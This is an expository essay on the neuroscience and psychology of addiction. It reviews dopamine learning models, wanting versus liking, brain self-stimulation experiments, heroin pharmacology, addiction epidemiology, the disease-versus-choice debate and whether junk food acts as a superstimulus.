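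Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014) argued in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor* that cocaine was the wrong drug for the test. Cocaine slows the removal of released dopamine but tends to inhibit the firing of dopamine neurons, whereas nicotine increases the short bursts of firing thought to carry the prediction error. They trained rats with either food or nicotine, added a second cue, and measured how often the rats chose a lever that turned on that cue.

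With food, the rats showed blocking. Rats for which the second cue was the only predictor made 69 percent of their presses on the lever, compared with 59 percent for rats that already had another predictor. With nicotine, the figures were 55 and 57 percent, which showed no sign of blocking. But 55 percent was not reliably above chance, so the rats had learned little about the second cue even when nothing should have blocked it. The difference between food and nicotine also fell short of statistical significance (p = 0.08).

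The seven rats that had responded most to the first nicotine cue made 74 percent of their presses on the second cue's lever. Redish counts this as support for the model because, in his view, only a minority of animals come to overvalue a drug. Seven rats are weak evidence for that conclusion, and the 2004 model did not limit its prediction to a minority.

*Disordered gambling* (2014) raises a different problem with Redish's model, which implies that only drugs can create addiction. That is hard to defend if gambling can create it too. The review also reports that tests of the model in humans have given equivocal results. Redish has since argued that addiction can come from many faults in decision-making, some of which need no drug, and that these faults vary from person to person.

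### Wanting without liking

A model of learned value explains little about pleasure. In the 1980s most researchers thought dopamine was the brain's mechanism for pleasure. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* recounts the neuroscientist Roy Wise's proposal that the brain translates dopamine signals into euphoria and "yumminess". The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge believed this too, but they describe a problem with it in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*. Repeated drug use can make the dopamine system more reactive. If dopamine caused pleasure, long-term users should enjoy each dose more and be able to take less, but nobody thinks "more pleasure, less drug" describes addiction.

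Berridge's taste experiments changed researchers' minds about dopamine's role in pleasure. Rats make different facial expressions in response to pleasant and disgusting tastes, so researchers can estimate how much a rat likes a food without relying on how hard it works to get it. Changing dopamine levels altered the rats' pursuit of rewards but not their expressions of pleasure. Drugs that act on the brain's opioid receptors did alter those expressions.

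Other laboratories found a similar split between wanting a reward and liking it. According to *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, rats with raised dopamine run more eagerly towards sweet food, work harder for it and eat more, and blocking dopamine has the opposite effect. Genetically increasing one type of dopamine receptor made animals less willing to work for a reward but left their liking reactions intact.

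Berridge and Robinson called the pull towards a reward "wanting" and the pleasure of having it "liking". People can report the two separately. According to *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), drugs that block dopamine receptors and diets that reduce dopamine release lowered people's reports of wanting more food, cocaine or heroin, but not their ratings of how pleasant they found them.

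In Robinson and Berridge's theory, repeated heavy drug use makes the dopamine system of susceptible people over-reactive, and the change can last for years. Cues such as a pipe or a street corner then provoke intense wanting, while liking stays the same or declines. A person may therefore want the next dose even when they know from long experience that it will disappoint.

### Does dopamine teach or motivate?

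The prediction-error theory and the wanting theory are partly compatible. In Redish's model, dopamine teaches the learner the value of a situation, and that value draws the learner towards the situation, which Redish considers closer to wanting than to liking. Robinson and Berridge hold that dopamine also makes a cue attractive at the moment the animal meets it. The two accounts predict different results if an experimenter raises dopamine in an animal that has finished learning. If dopamine is purely a teaching signal, the animal's behaviour should change only after further experience, but if dopamine creates wanting, the behaviour should change immediately. Schultz and colleagues suggested that dopamine might do both, influencing choices directly as well as adjusting what the animal has learned.

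Researchers also disagree about how much wanting and liking differ in ordinary life. The 2025 review that reports the human ratings argues that wanting normally works by changing the value of a reward. It attributes the exceptions, at least often, to artificial interference with dopamine, for example by cocaine or amphetamine. If so, wanting without liking is mostly a sign of a disturbed system, and finding it in someone who uses a product would be evidence that the product had done something abnormal. If wanting and liking routinely differ, the same finding would be much weaker evidence, because people would often want ordinary things more than they enjoyed them.

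### Cells that respond to both food and drugs

The claim that drugs hijack the brain's reward system depends on drugs and natural rewards acting on the same system. For a long time, the evidence for this came mostly from comparing separate experiments on different animals. Tan, Browne and colleagues (2024), in *Drugs of abuse hijack a mesolimbic pathway that processes homeostatic need*, followed individual neurons in the nucleus accumbens of mice as the animals ate, drank, and received cocaine or morphine.

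The neurons were of two kinds, D1 and D2, named after their dopamine receptors. Mice sought out places where researchers stimulated their D1 neurons and avoided places where their D2 neurons were stimulated. Only 5 of 111 D1 neurons responded to cocaine but not to food or water, and only 5 of 85 responded to morphine but not to food or water. The D1 neurons that responded to food, water and cocaine responded most strongly to cocaine. The overlap was less complete in D2 neurons, where 41 of the 116 that morphine activated responded to neither food nor water.

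Some D1 neurons responded more strongly to cocaine with each day of treatment, and morphine had a similar effect on some neurons of both kinds. The researchers had not seen this with repeated food and water. This increase is reminiscent of Redish's model, but these neurons receive dopamine rather than release it, so their activity does not directly measure prediction error. The effects also outlasted the drugs. When hungry mice ate two days after their last dose of cocaine, fewer D1 neurons responded and their activity was less coordinated.

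Hungry mice also ate less in the half hour after a dose of either drug, and five days of treatment reduced their eating, drinking and weight. Silencing neurons in the nucleus accumbens prevented these changes, as did disabling a gene called *Rheb* there. This is good evidence that the drugs suppress eating through the nucleus accumbens. The evidence that they do so by being more rewarding than food is weaker, because hungry mice ate less when their D1 neurons were artificially stimulated, but also when their D2 neurons were, even though they disliked the D2 stimulation.

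All the mice were male, and the experimenters injected the drugs, so the mice never chose to take them. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that animals may work harder for drugs than for natural rewards and still not prefer the drugs when given a choice between the two.

### What would justify the word "hijack"?

A drug does not hijack neurons merely by activating the same ones that natural rewards do. A new food that a mouse came to like would presumably activate many of those cells too, and we would not call that hijacking. The drug must also influence behavior more strongly than natural rewards do, and whether researchers find that it does depends on how they measure it.

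One way to measure how much a rat values a reward is to require more lever presses for each one than for the last (one, two, four, eight and so on) and record when the rat gives up. By this measure, rats value cocaine more than saccharin, an artificial sweetener. But when Serge Ahmed's laboratory offered the same rats a choice between the two, they reliably took the saccharin. Redish suggests that the two tests engage different decision systems, one based on habit and the other on considering outcomes. A minority of rats choose cocaine in the second test, and these are also the rats that will cross an electrified floor to get it.

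Better evidence would be a failure of the learning that normally corrects an animal's choices. Researchers can test for this by making a reward worse, for example by pairing a food with a drug that causes nausea. A rat that considers outcomes stops pressing the lever for that food, whereas a rat acting from habit continues. Several studies suggest that cocaine, amphetamine and alcohol push behaviour towards habit. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2013) models how this could lead to drug use that people themselves call a mistake. In the model, drugs gradually bias low-level habits towards drug-seeking, even when the user, on reflection, places a low value on the drug. Habit can't be the whole explanation, though, because, as Redish observes, someone who robs a store to pay for drugs is not following a well-practised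 routine.

Hijacking requires harm as well as a fault in learning, and even a clear fault would not establish harm. Redish borrows a distinction from the philosopher of psychiatry Jerome Wakefield, who holds that a disorder requires both dysfunction and harm. Synaesthesia, in which people may see colours when they hear sounds, is a dysfunction on this view but is usually harmless. If a fault in learning keeps people using a drug they sincerely want to give up, that would be good evidence of harm.

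The main objection to the word "hijacking" is that it implies people have lost control of their actions. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction Between Choice and Compulsion*, agree that dopamine is central to addiction and that people can do little to control their dopamine system directly, but they deny that this leaves people with no control over how it affects their actions. People can't decide what their eyes show them either, but they can decide how to act on it. Evidence on drug use fits this view better than it fits the idea of hijacking. Consumption falls when prices rise, and cocaine users offered money instead of the drug choose cocaine less often as the sum increases. Most animals that can give themselves drugs also stop when the drugs become hard enough to get. A minority continue, and Redish notes that the proportion is similar to that of human users who become addicted.

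## What happens when reward is delivered straight to the brain?

An electrode or a drug can reward an animal without feeding it, warming it or giving it company. Experiments with both show that rewards that bypass the senses can override natural ones, but the extent depends on what else the animal can do.

### Olds and Milner's rats

James Olds and Peter Milner found the effect by accident at McGill University in Montreal. They meant to put electrodes into a region of the rat midbrain involved in sleep. Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, recounts that Olds was new to the surgery and that the electrode in his first rat ended up well forward of its target. Olds let the rat move freely on a table top and switched the current on from time to time. The rat tended to go back to the corner where it had received the current, and when Olds picked another corner, its preference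 changed too.

Other researchers had already stimulated the same regions. In 1936 Erna and Frederic Gibbs tested more than 400 sites in the brains of cats and found three where stimulation made the animals purr, all in the area where Olds later found his highest rates of self-stimulation. But they were studying convulsions. Norgren thinks Olds recognized a reward because he had trained in the psychology of learning.

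The 1954 paper covers 15 rats with electrodes in various parts of the brain. Each rat could press a lever to send a brief current to its brain. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains that a rat counted as responding in any 30-second interval in which it pressed the lever at least once. SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation* reports that the four rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the front of the brain, responded in 75 to 92 percent of intervals when the current was on and 6 to 21 percent when it was off. Two rats with electrodes in another area pressed the lever only when the current was off, so the stimulation was probably unpleasant.

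These percentages are a poor measure of how fast the rats pressed, since a rat could score 100 percent with only 120 presses an hour. In the paper, one septal rat averaged 742 presses an hour, and another rat reached 1,920 an hour, but only during the stretches when it was pressing. Popular accounts often quote 2,000 or even 7,000 an hour, as if the 1954 rats had sustained that rate. Olds himself, in an account that HedWeb's *James Olds* reproduces, described an early rat that pressed only about once every five seconds. After he cut the current, it pressed about seven more times and went to sleep.

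Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, later found higher rates, which depended on where the electrode was. Rats pressed about 200 times an hour for stimulation at the front of the forebrain, often about 5,000 times for the posterior hypothalamus, and up to 7,000 for one part of the midbrain. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus kept up more than 2,000 presses an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then started again at the same rate. But a rat with a septal electrode that pressed 1,000 times in a daily one-hour session made only 1,000 presses in 24 hours when it had the lever all day. So some brain stimulation satiates, much as eating does. Stimulating dopamine neurons may not, since mice in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra* showed no satiation of this kind.

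A fast rate of pressing is also a poor measure of how much an animal values something. A rat can press again immediately after half a second of current, whereas a pellet of food takes time to chew. Olds's other tests are more informative. He made rats cross an electrified grid between two levers and raised the shock until they refused. Well-fed rats accepted far more painful shocks for brain stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food accepted for a meal. In a maze, rats learned almost as quickly for stimulation as for food. Their first run of the day, before they had received any current that day, took more than 100 seconds on the first day and 12 on the fourth, so they must have remembered what was at the end.

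### Rats that starved beside food

The best-known claim about these experiments is that rats will starve to death rather than stop pressing. It comes largely from Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the Availability of Rewarding Septal and Hypothalamic Stimulation on Bar Pressing for Food under Conditions of Deprivation*. They put hungry rats in a box with two levers, one for food and one for brain stimulation, for one hour a day. The rats could eat only during that hour. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of it on stimulation that they ate too little to survive, while rats with septal electrodes ate enough.

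The one-hour limit matters because it forces rats to choose between food and stimulation. In *Continuous Opportunity for Reinforcing Brain Stimulation*, Valenstein and Beer (1964) gave rats access to both around the clock for weeks. The rats pressed for stimulation thousands of times a day, but they also ate, slept, groomed and kept up their weight.

How much stimulation rats seek also depends on the effort required. In *Electrical Brain Stimulation and Food Reinforcement Dissociated by Demand Elasticity*, Hursh and Natelson (1981) let rats choose between levers for food and stimulation, then raised the number of presses each required. The rats took a great deal of stimulation when both levers required few presses. As the requirement rose, they cut back sharply on stimulation but kept earning nearly the same amount of food, treating food as what economists call a necessity and stimulation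 as a luxury.

Routtenberg and Lindy's result is still remarkable, because a starving animal with an hour to eat should eat. It shows that an animal can choose stimulation at some brain sites over food it needs to survive, though not that it will do so whenever the two compete.

### Human patients

The psychiatrist Robert Heath began implanting electrodes in patients at Tulane University in New Orleans in 1950. In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), he described a man with epilepsy who carried a set of buttons, each connected to a different part of his brain. The septal button gave him pleasant, sexual feelings, but he most often pressed the one connected to his thalamus, which made him feel that he was about to recover a memory. He never could, which frustrated him. His case suggests that a rat pressing a lever to stimulate its brain isn't necessarily feeling pleasure.

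Heath's most notorious patient was a 24-year-old gay man known as B-19. In 1972 Heath and Charles Moan reported that they had stimulated the man's septal area to try to make him heterosexual, and had arranged for him to have sex with a female prostitute. When B-19 was given a button that delivered the stimulation, he pressed it as many as 1,500 times in a three-hour session, and he protested when the researchers disconnected him. Heath described his state as intense pleasure. But Kent Berridge, who separated wanting from liking in rats, has pointed out that the published reports contain plenty of evidence that B-19 wanted to press the button and felt sexual urges, but little evidence that he plainly said the stimulation itself felt good.

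The attempt to change B-19's sexuality was indefensible, and Heath's patients were too ill and too dependent on him for their care to refuse freely. The evidence is also poor. Heath had few patients and ran no double-blind comparison of real and sham stimulation, and the people who interpreted the patients' behaviour had promised results.

A better documented case involves a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her thalamus to treat chronic pain. Portenoy and colleagues (1986) report in *Compulsive Thalamic Self-Stimulation* that the electrode also produced erotic sensations, and that she came to stimulate herself all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family. She developed an ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial, and tampered with the device to increase the current. At times she begged her family to keep it from her, then demanded it back.

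Her requests to have it taken away are stronger evidence of hijacking than any rate of pressing, because they show that what she did conflicted with what she wanted for herself. But she is one patient, whose doctors published her case because it was unusual, and she had severe pain that the device was meant to relieve. Her case can't tell us how often people with such an electrode would behave as she did.

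### Mice that accept shocks

Olds's electrodes excited every cell near the tip. Researchers can now stimulate dopamine neurons alone by using a virus to give them a light-sensitive protein, then shining a laser on them through an optical fibre. Pascoli (2018), in *Stochastic synaptic plasticity underlying compulsion in a model of addiction*, let mice do this to themselves by pressing a lever. After almost two weeks of daily 40-minute sessions, a randomly chosen third of presses also brought a brief shock to the feet. About 60 percent of the mice carried on, and the other 40 percent cut back sharply (Nature News, *Brain circuits of compulsive drug addiction identified*, 2018).

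The two groups had pressed about equally often before the shocks began. The mice that persisted had stronger connections from the orbitofrontal cortex, which is involved in decisions, to the dorsal striatum, which is involved in voluntary action. When the researchers weakened these connections, those mice became less willing to risk a shock. When they strengthened the connections in the mice that had given up, those mice started pressing again. Each change lasted six days. The mice were genetically identical, according to Medical Xpress' *Drugs of abuse* (2018), so inherited differences can't explain why only some persisted.

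Cocaine produced the same division in later experiments at the same Geneva laboratory, but far fewer ordinary mice persisted. Li, Simmler and colleagues traced much of the gap to serotonin, another chemical messenger, in *Synaptic mechanism underlying serotonin modulation of transition to cocaine addiction* (2021). Cocaine raises both dopamine and serotonin, whereas the laser acts only on dopamine neurons. They bred mice in which cocaine could not raise serotonin, and gave other mice the laser together with citalopram, an antidepressant that raises serotonin. The table also includes ordinary mice from *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum* (Pascoli, Hiver and colleagues, 2022).

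| Reward | Serotonin | Mice that persisted despite shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Laser on dopamine neurons | Not raised | 15 of 25 (60%) |
| Laser on dopamine neurons | Raised by citalopram | 4 of 26 (15%) |
| Cocaine | Raised by cocaine | 3 of 26 (12%) |
| Cocaine | Not raised | 14 of 25 (56%) |
| Cocaine (2022 study) | Raised by cocaine | 8 of 35 (23%) |

Serotonin weakens signals from the orbitofrontal cortex to the striatum, which probably makes lasting changes there less likely. Cocaine raises serotonin as well as dopamine, so it partly protects against an effect of its own dopamine surge. A reward that raised only dopamine might be more dangerous than most existing drugs. However, three days of a drug that acts on one of the serotonin receptors involved did not stop mice that were already persisting.

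Neither how much cocaine a mouse had taken nor how hard it would work for a dose predicted whether it would persist once the shocks began. Pascoli and colleagues found that cocaine had strengthened some of these connections in every mouse by the end of training. A second set grew stronger only after the shocks began, and only in the mice that persisted. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that addiction is simply the total effect of many doses.

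Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, suggest a different reason why some animals persist. A midbrain area involved in defence responded less to shocks in the mice that carried on, and suppressing it made other mice more resistant to shocks. Perhaps some animals persist because the punishment affects them less, and not because they want the reward more. Li and colleagues found no difference in how quickly their two groups reacted to a hot plate, which is evidence against a general insensitivity to pain. But a mouse could feel a shock normally and still respond less to the threat of another. In Yang's experiment, the two groups also differed in how much they had stimulated themselves during training, unlike the mice in Geneva.

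The shocks in the cocaine experiments and in Yang's were mild, at 0.2 milliamperes for half a second, and the boxes offered the mice no other reward to work for. The experiments show that some mice will accept shocks to get the reward and others won't, but they don't show what the mice that accepted shocks would do if they had something better to choose.

### What heroin does

Heroin is morphine with two small chemical groups attached. These groups make it dissolve more easily in fat, so it passes from the blood into the brain faster than morphine does. Enzymes then strip the groups off, leaving morphine and a close relative. Both bind to mu-opioid receptors, as do the body's own opioids, such as endorphins.

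An active mu receptor makes its cell less likely to fire by letting potassium flow out. It also reduces the calcium that enters at the nerve ending, so the cell releases less of its messenger. Heroin can still raise dopamine because many of the cells it quiets normally hold back dopamine neurons. Those neurons then fire more, producing the surge that, in Redish's model, no amount of expectation can cancel. Heroin also acts on opioid receptors elsewhere that contribute to pleasure and pain relief. Its action in the brainstem slows breathing, which is how an overdose kills.

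Tolerance means that the same dose has less effect, so a heroin user needs more to get the original effect. After heavy use, the cell modifies its opioid receptors so that they signal less well, and takes some of them in from the surface. Opioids also suppress an enzyme that makes cyclic AMP, a messenger inside the cell, and over days or weeks the cell compensates by increasing the enzyme's activity.

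When heroin wears off, the body's adaptations to it persist for a while without the drug to counteract them, and cells that the drug had quieted become overactive. In one brainstem nucleus, this releases excess noradrenaline, which contributes to the sweating, racing heart and anxiety of withdrawal. A similar rebound in the gut causes cramps and diarrhoea. Symptoms usually start 8 to 24 hours after the last dose and last four to ten days.

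Tolerance is also partly learned. Siegel and colleagues (1982), in *Heroin "Overdose" Death*, gave rats increasing doses of heroin in one room and then a very large dose. The large dose killed about a third of the rats that received it in the usual room, about two thirds of those that received it in a different room, and nearly all of those that had never had heroin before. The familiar room apparently prompted the body to prepare for the drug. This learning may help explain why a person can die from a dose they have survived before if they take it somewhere new.

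Relief from withdrawal gives users a second motive to take a drug. But withdrawal can't fully explain addiction, because people relapse long after their symptoms have gone. Cocaine is also addictive, although stopping it causes much milder physical symptoms than stopping heroin. Hospital patients who receive morphine for long enough also develop tolerance and withdrawal, but most don't seek out heroin when they get home.

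### Were drugs new to human ancestors?

Nesse and Berridge's *Psychoactive drug use in evolutionary perspective* claims that pure drugs and injection are new, and the dates support this. Chemists isolated morphine from opium in the early nineteenth century, doctors adopted the hypodermic syringe in the 1850s, and Bayer began selling heroin in 1898, all too recently for natural selection to have responded.

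Sullivan and Hagen (2002) note in *Psychotropic substance-seeking* that nicotine, cocaine and many similar compounds evolved as plant defences because they poison or deter the animals that eat them. A compound that disrupts an insect's nervous system will often affect a mammal's too, since both use many of the same chemical messengers. An animal should find a nerve poison aversive, so if human ancestors adapted to these poisons over millions of years, it is puzzling that people enjoy them.

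One answer is that small amounts of the poison were useful. Nicotine kills intestinal worms, for example. In *Tobacco Use vs. Helminths in Congo Basin Hunter-Gatherers*, Roulette and colleagues (2014) studied Aka men in central Africa, many of whom smoke heavily and have worms. Men with more nicotine by-product in their saliva had fewer worms. After the researchers gave men a deworming drug, the by-product fell over the next two weeks, perhaps because the men had less need to smoke. This is suggestive, but tobacco reached Africa only about five hundred years ago, so if the Aka evolved a tendency to dose themselves, they must have done so with other plants, and nobody has shown which.

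The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they are strongest for different products. Andean people have chewed coca leaves for thousands of years, and chewing releases cocaine slowly and in small amounts. Smoking crack cocaine delivers far more within seconds, so an adaptation for handling coca leaves would offer little protection against it. A long history of exposure also doesn't show which effects the brain rewards, since selection for breaking a poison down quickly is compatible with enjoying it or loathing it. The history of exposure is harder to apply to heroin, as there is little reason to think opium poppies were an important part of the ancestral diet.

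### How many users become addicted?

Neither account explains why two people can take the same drug and only one become addicted. Li and colleagues estimate that about 20 percent of long-term cocaine users lose control. In *Comparative Epidemiology of Dependence on Tobacco, Alcohol, Controlled Substances, and Inhalants*, Anthony, Warner and Kessler (1994) used a household survey of Americans aged 15 to 54 to calculate what share of people who had ever tried a drug had been dependent on it at some time. The share was 32 percent for tobacco, 23 percent for heroin, 17 percent for cocaine, 15 percent for alcohol and 9 percent for cannabis.

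The heroin figure is the least reliable, because few people in the survey had tried it and household surveys miss prisoners, homeless people and the dead. The figures also cover only people who chose to try each drug. Many people refuse heroin because they expect it would change what they want, and nobody knows how they would have fared. Still, tobacco comes first even though a cigarette is a much weaker experience than an injection of heroin, so a drug's intensity is evidently only part of what makes it addictive. Cigarettes are legal and cheap, and a smoker takes hundreds of small doses a day.

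During the Vietnam War, heroin was cheap and very pure in South Vietnam in 1971, and American soldiers mostly smoked or sniffed it. The sociologist Lee Robins led interviews with about 900 men who had returned to the United States that September. Robins (1993) reports in *Vietnam Veterans' Rapid Recovery from Heroin Addiction* that almost half of the army's enlisted men had tried heroin or opium in Vietnam, and one in five had become addicted there. Few of the addicted men had received any treatment, but only 5 percent relapsed within ten months of coming home and 12 percent within three years.

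About half of the men who had been addicted used heroin again after their return. Most of those who did were not addicted again, which contradicts the belief that a single dose restarts addiction. The result surprised many people because most heroin users who left American treatment programmes at the time relapsed.

Critics have good reasons not to generalize from the soldiers. They were young, most had been addicted for less than a year, and the army would not let them fly home until they passed a urine test. At home heroin was expensive, weak and illegal, and buying it meant finding a dealer. The men had also left behind the streets and friends they associated with the drug. According to Robinson and Berridge's theory, losing those cues should have reduced their wanting even if their dopamine systems stayed over-reactive. So the study doesn't refute theories based on lasting changes in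 the brain, but it shows that such changes, if the men had them, seldom determined their later behavior.

### What else could the animal choose?

In the late 1970s, the psychologist Bruce Alexander suspected that laboratory rats took drugs because they had nothing else to do. He and his colleagues at Simon Fraser University built Rat Park, a large enclosure with nesting places and objects to play with, where males and females lived together. Rats in the park and rats kept alone in small cages could choose between plain water and morphine dissolved in sugar water to hide its bitter taste. The caged rats drank much more morphine, up to 19 times as much in one comparison.

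Rat Park is too weak to prove that isolation causes addiction, though it became famous as proof. The groups were small, the rats may have drunk the sweetened morphine for the sugar, and drinking morphine is a slow way to take it. Bozarth, Murray and Wise reported in 1989 that rats living in groups learned to give themselves intravenous heroin and cocaine much as isolated rats did. Petrie (1996), in *Environment Is Not the Most Important Variable in Determining Oral Morphine Consumption in Wistar Rats*, repeated the drinking experiment and did not find the effect. He suggested that the supplier's rats had changed genetically in the meantime. Other experiments have found that richer housing reduces drug-taking, and they support Alexander's idea better than his own experiment does.

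Serge Ahmed's laboratory took a more direct approach, giving rats a choice between cocaine and saccharin. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* (2007), Lenoir and colleagues report that 94 percent of the rats preferred saccharin. Neither larger doses of cocaine nor a history of escalating cocaine use reversed the preference.

But the result depends on the timing of the choices. Lenoir's rats had several minutes between choices, long enough for much of a dose to wear off. When Vandaele and Ahmed made rats choose again while cocaine was still affecting them, the rats chose it much more often. Cocaine suppresses appetite, as it did in Tan's hungry mice, so a rat that has just had some finds sweet water less attractive. One dose can therefore make a rat more likely to take another, even though sober rats usually turn down the first.

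Social contact competes with drugs even more strongly. Venniro and colleagues (2018), in *Volitional Social Interaction Prevents Drug Addiction in Rat Models*, trained rats to press one lever for methamphetamine or heroin and another to open a door to a second rat for one minute. Nearly all chose the other rat, including those that met the researchers' criteria for addiction. The preference weakened when the door opened only after a delay or when opening it brought a shock. The effect of delay matters for people because the rewards that compete with a drug, such as a repaired marriage or a steady job, often take months to arrive.

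Judged by strength, cocaine and methamphetamine mostly lose to a good alternative that is available immediately. They do better when the alternative is missing, delayed or harder to get. The main exception is Routtenberg and Lindy's rats, which chose direct stimulation of the hypothalamus even though they were starving and food was right beside them.

### Disease or choice?

Gene Heyman, a psychologist, argues in *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* (2009) that addicted people respond to costs and benefits like everyone else, but compare them over too short a period. A sketch with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Let n be the number of days out of the last ten on which someone used a drug:

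value of a day with the drug = 8 − 0.6n

value of a day without it = 6 − 0.6n

Whatever n is, using the drug today is better by 2. Someone who considers only today will therefore always use it, and ends up with n = 10 and days worth 2, while someone who never used it would have days worth 6. Quitting is hard because the first sober day is worth 0, and the first four are all worse than continuing to use.

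Heyman's main evidence is that most people who become addicted eventually stop. *Probability and Predictors of Remission from Lifetime Nicotine, Alcohol, Cannabis or Cocaine Dependence* (Lopez-Quintero et al., 2011) used another large American survey to estimate that 84 percent of people dependent on nicotine would stop being dependent at some point in their lives, as would 91 percent of those dependent on alcohol and 99 percent of those dependent on cocaine. Many stop without treatment, and they tend to give ordinary reasons such as children, money or the law. Clinicians see a lower rate of recovery because the people who keep relapsing keep returning to clinics.

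The opposing view became prominent when Alan Leshner, then head of the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, published *Addiction Is a Brain Disease, and It Matters* (1997). Its defenders point out that long-term drug use changes the brain. Brain scans, for example, have repeatedly found fewer available D2 dopamine receptors in people addicted to cocaine. Defenders also point out that inherited differences account for roughly half of the variation in who becomes addicted, and that relapse is common, as in asthma or diabetes.

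Scans of people who are already addicted can't show whether a brain difference came before the addiction or after it. Morgan and colleagues (2002), in *Social Dominance in Monkeys*, scanned macaques before and after moving them from single cages into groups. Available D2 receptors increased in the animals that became dominant, and those animals then took less cocaine than the subordinate ones. So a difference that looks like drug damage can exist before any drug use and depend on social position. Heyman adds that all learning changes the brain, so a change by itself isn't evidence of disease.

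The high remission rates do not settle the matter in Heyman's favour either. Heilig and colleagues (2021) reply in *Addiction as a Brain Disease Revised* that surveys include many mild cases, and that people recover from plenty of diseases without treatment. They also deny that a brain disease has to abolish choice. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what to call addiction. The rest is about how large an incentive it takes to change what a person does, and for how many people no realistic incentive is enough.

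Incentives can be very effective when they are large and certain. American doctors with addictions often have to pass random drug tests for five years to keep their licences, and *Five Year Outcomes in a Cohort Study of Physicians Treated for Substance Use Disorders in the United States* (McLellan et al., 2008) found that about four in five never failed one. Doctors also get better treatment than most people with a heroin addiction, who have much less to lose, but medication helps people without such a career at stake. *Mortality Risk during and after Opioid Substitution Treatment* (Sordo et al., 2017) found that the death rate among people addicted to opioids was about a third as high while they were taking methadone as when they were out of treatment. Methadone acts on the same receptors as heroin, but slowly and for a day or more, so it prevents withdrawal without the rush of an injection.

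## Is junk food a superstimulus?

"Junk food" has no scientific definition, so researchers mostly study two narrower categories, ultra-processed food and hyperpalatable food. Ultra-processed food is the last of four groups in the Nova classification, which sorts foods by how manufacturers make them. *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines on weight* (Dicken, Jassil and colleagues, 2025) describes it as industrial formulations that combine extracts of original foods with additives and industrial ingredients. Examples include sweets, breakfast cereals and mass-produced bread.

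Hyperpalatable food is a category based on nutrients. Fazzino and colleagues defined it in 2019 as food that combines fat with sodium, fat with simple sugars, or carbohydrate with sodium, with both nutrients above a set amount, according to *Food-level predictors of self-reported liking and hedonic overeating* (Finlayson, Allen and colleagues, 2025). Despite the name, the definition doesn't require anyone to like the food, and ordinary salted bread meets it. The category is also distinct from ultra-processed food, since it includes home-made butter cake, which isn't ultra-processed, and excludes diet soda, which is.

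Definitions of highly processed food also disagree. *A Critical Review of the Science on "Highly" Processed Food Intake* (Rutigliani, Balagtas and Mattes, 2026) cites a study that applied Nova and three other systems to the diets of 7,447 people in Spain. The researchers divided people into fifths by how much highly processed food they ate. When Nova was compared with each of the other systems, fewer than a third of people fell in the same fifth under both. People who ate more highly processed food by Nova's definition had a higher body mass index (BMI, weight relative to height), but this was not true under the other three definitions. Louie (2026), in *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence*, objects that Nova's last group includes both sugary drinks and wholegrain bread with emulsifiers, so a finding about the whole group may not hold for either.

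### Fat and carbohydrate together

Neither category compares a food with a natural counterpart, as the test of strength requires. A more useful starting point is that many junk foods, such as doughnuts, chocolate, pizza and potato chips, are high in both fat and carbohydrate, while few natural foods are. Fruit, roots and honey supply carbohydrate with little fat, and meat supplies fat with almost no carbohydrate. Breast milk is the exception usually cited, and acorns are another.

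In *Supra-Additive Effects of Combining Fat and Carbohydrate on Food Reward* (2018), DiFeliceantonio and colleagues asked people to bid for snacks in an auction while a scanner recorded their brain activity. People offered more for snacks that combined fat and carbohydrate than for snacks that were mainly one or the other, even though all three kinds were equally familiar, well liked and high in calories. Responses in the dorsal striatum and other areas involved in valuing rewards were also stronger when people bid for the combined snacks. Since people liked all three kinds equally, the higher bids seem to reflect wanting more than liking.

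*Fat and Carbohydrate Interact to Potentiate Food Reward in Healthy Weight* (Perszyk, Hutelin and colleagues, 2021) repeated the auction with 60 Americans and found a less consistent effect. Participants could bid up to five dollars for each of 36 snacks, shown in 120-calorie portions. If their bid beat the computer's on a randomly chosen round, they paid it and got the snack. Otherwise they kept the money. The 30 people of healthy weight bid more for combined snacks than for carbohydrate snacks, but not reliably more than for fatty ones. The 30 heavier people showed no reliable preference among the three kinds. Years of eating such food may have dulled their response, as Perszyk and colleagues suggest, or the effect may have little to do with why people become obese. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it tested each person at only one weight.

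Animal experiments suggest how the combination of fat and carbohydrate might work. In *Snack food intake in ad libitum fed rats*, rats with unlimited ordinary food ate a mixture of fat and carbohydrate about as readily as potato chips, but did not eat either ingredient alone as readily. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that researchers used light to stimulate the vagus nerve in mice, which carries signals from the gut to the brain. Separate nerve cells detected fat and sugar, and mice sought out food that activated them. Kreeger, writing for the Monell Chemical Senses Center, where the team worked, reports that fat and sugar together raised dopamine and eating by more than the sum of their separate effects.

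Human diets provide weaker evidence. *The battle over "food addiction"* argues that fat is rewarding only when people eat it with carbohydrate, because people on low-carbohydrate, high-fat diets tend to eat less. But these diets also rule out bread, sweets and most snack foods, and any diet that restrictive might lead people to eat less.

### An evolved response or a learned one?

The preference for sweetness is innate. Newborn babies drink more of a liquid when it is sweeter, before they have had much chance to learn the preference. A taste for fat and carbohydrate together seems to depend more on experience. Perszyk and colleagues recruited only people who had lived in the United States for most of the previous five years, because they expected the effect to depend on having eaten American snacks before. If so, people inherit a way of learning which flavours bring energy, and they learn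 from the modern food they eat. A person could acquire a strong preference for doughnuts without inheriting a preference for anything like them.

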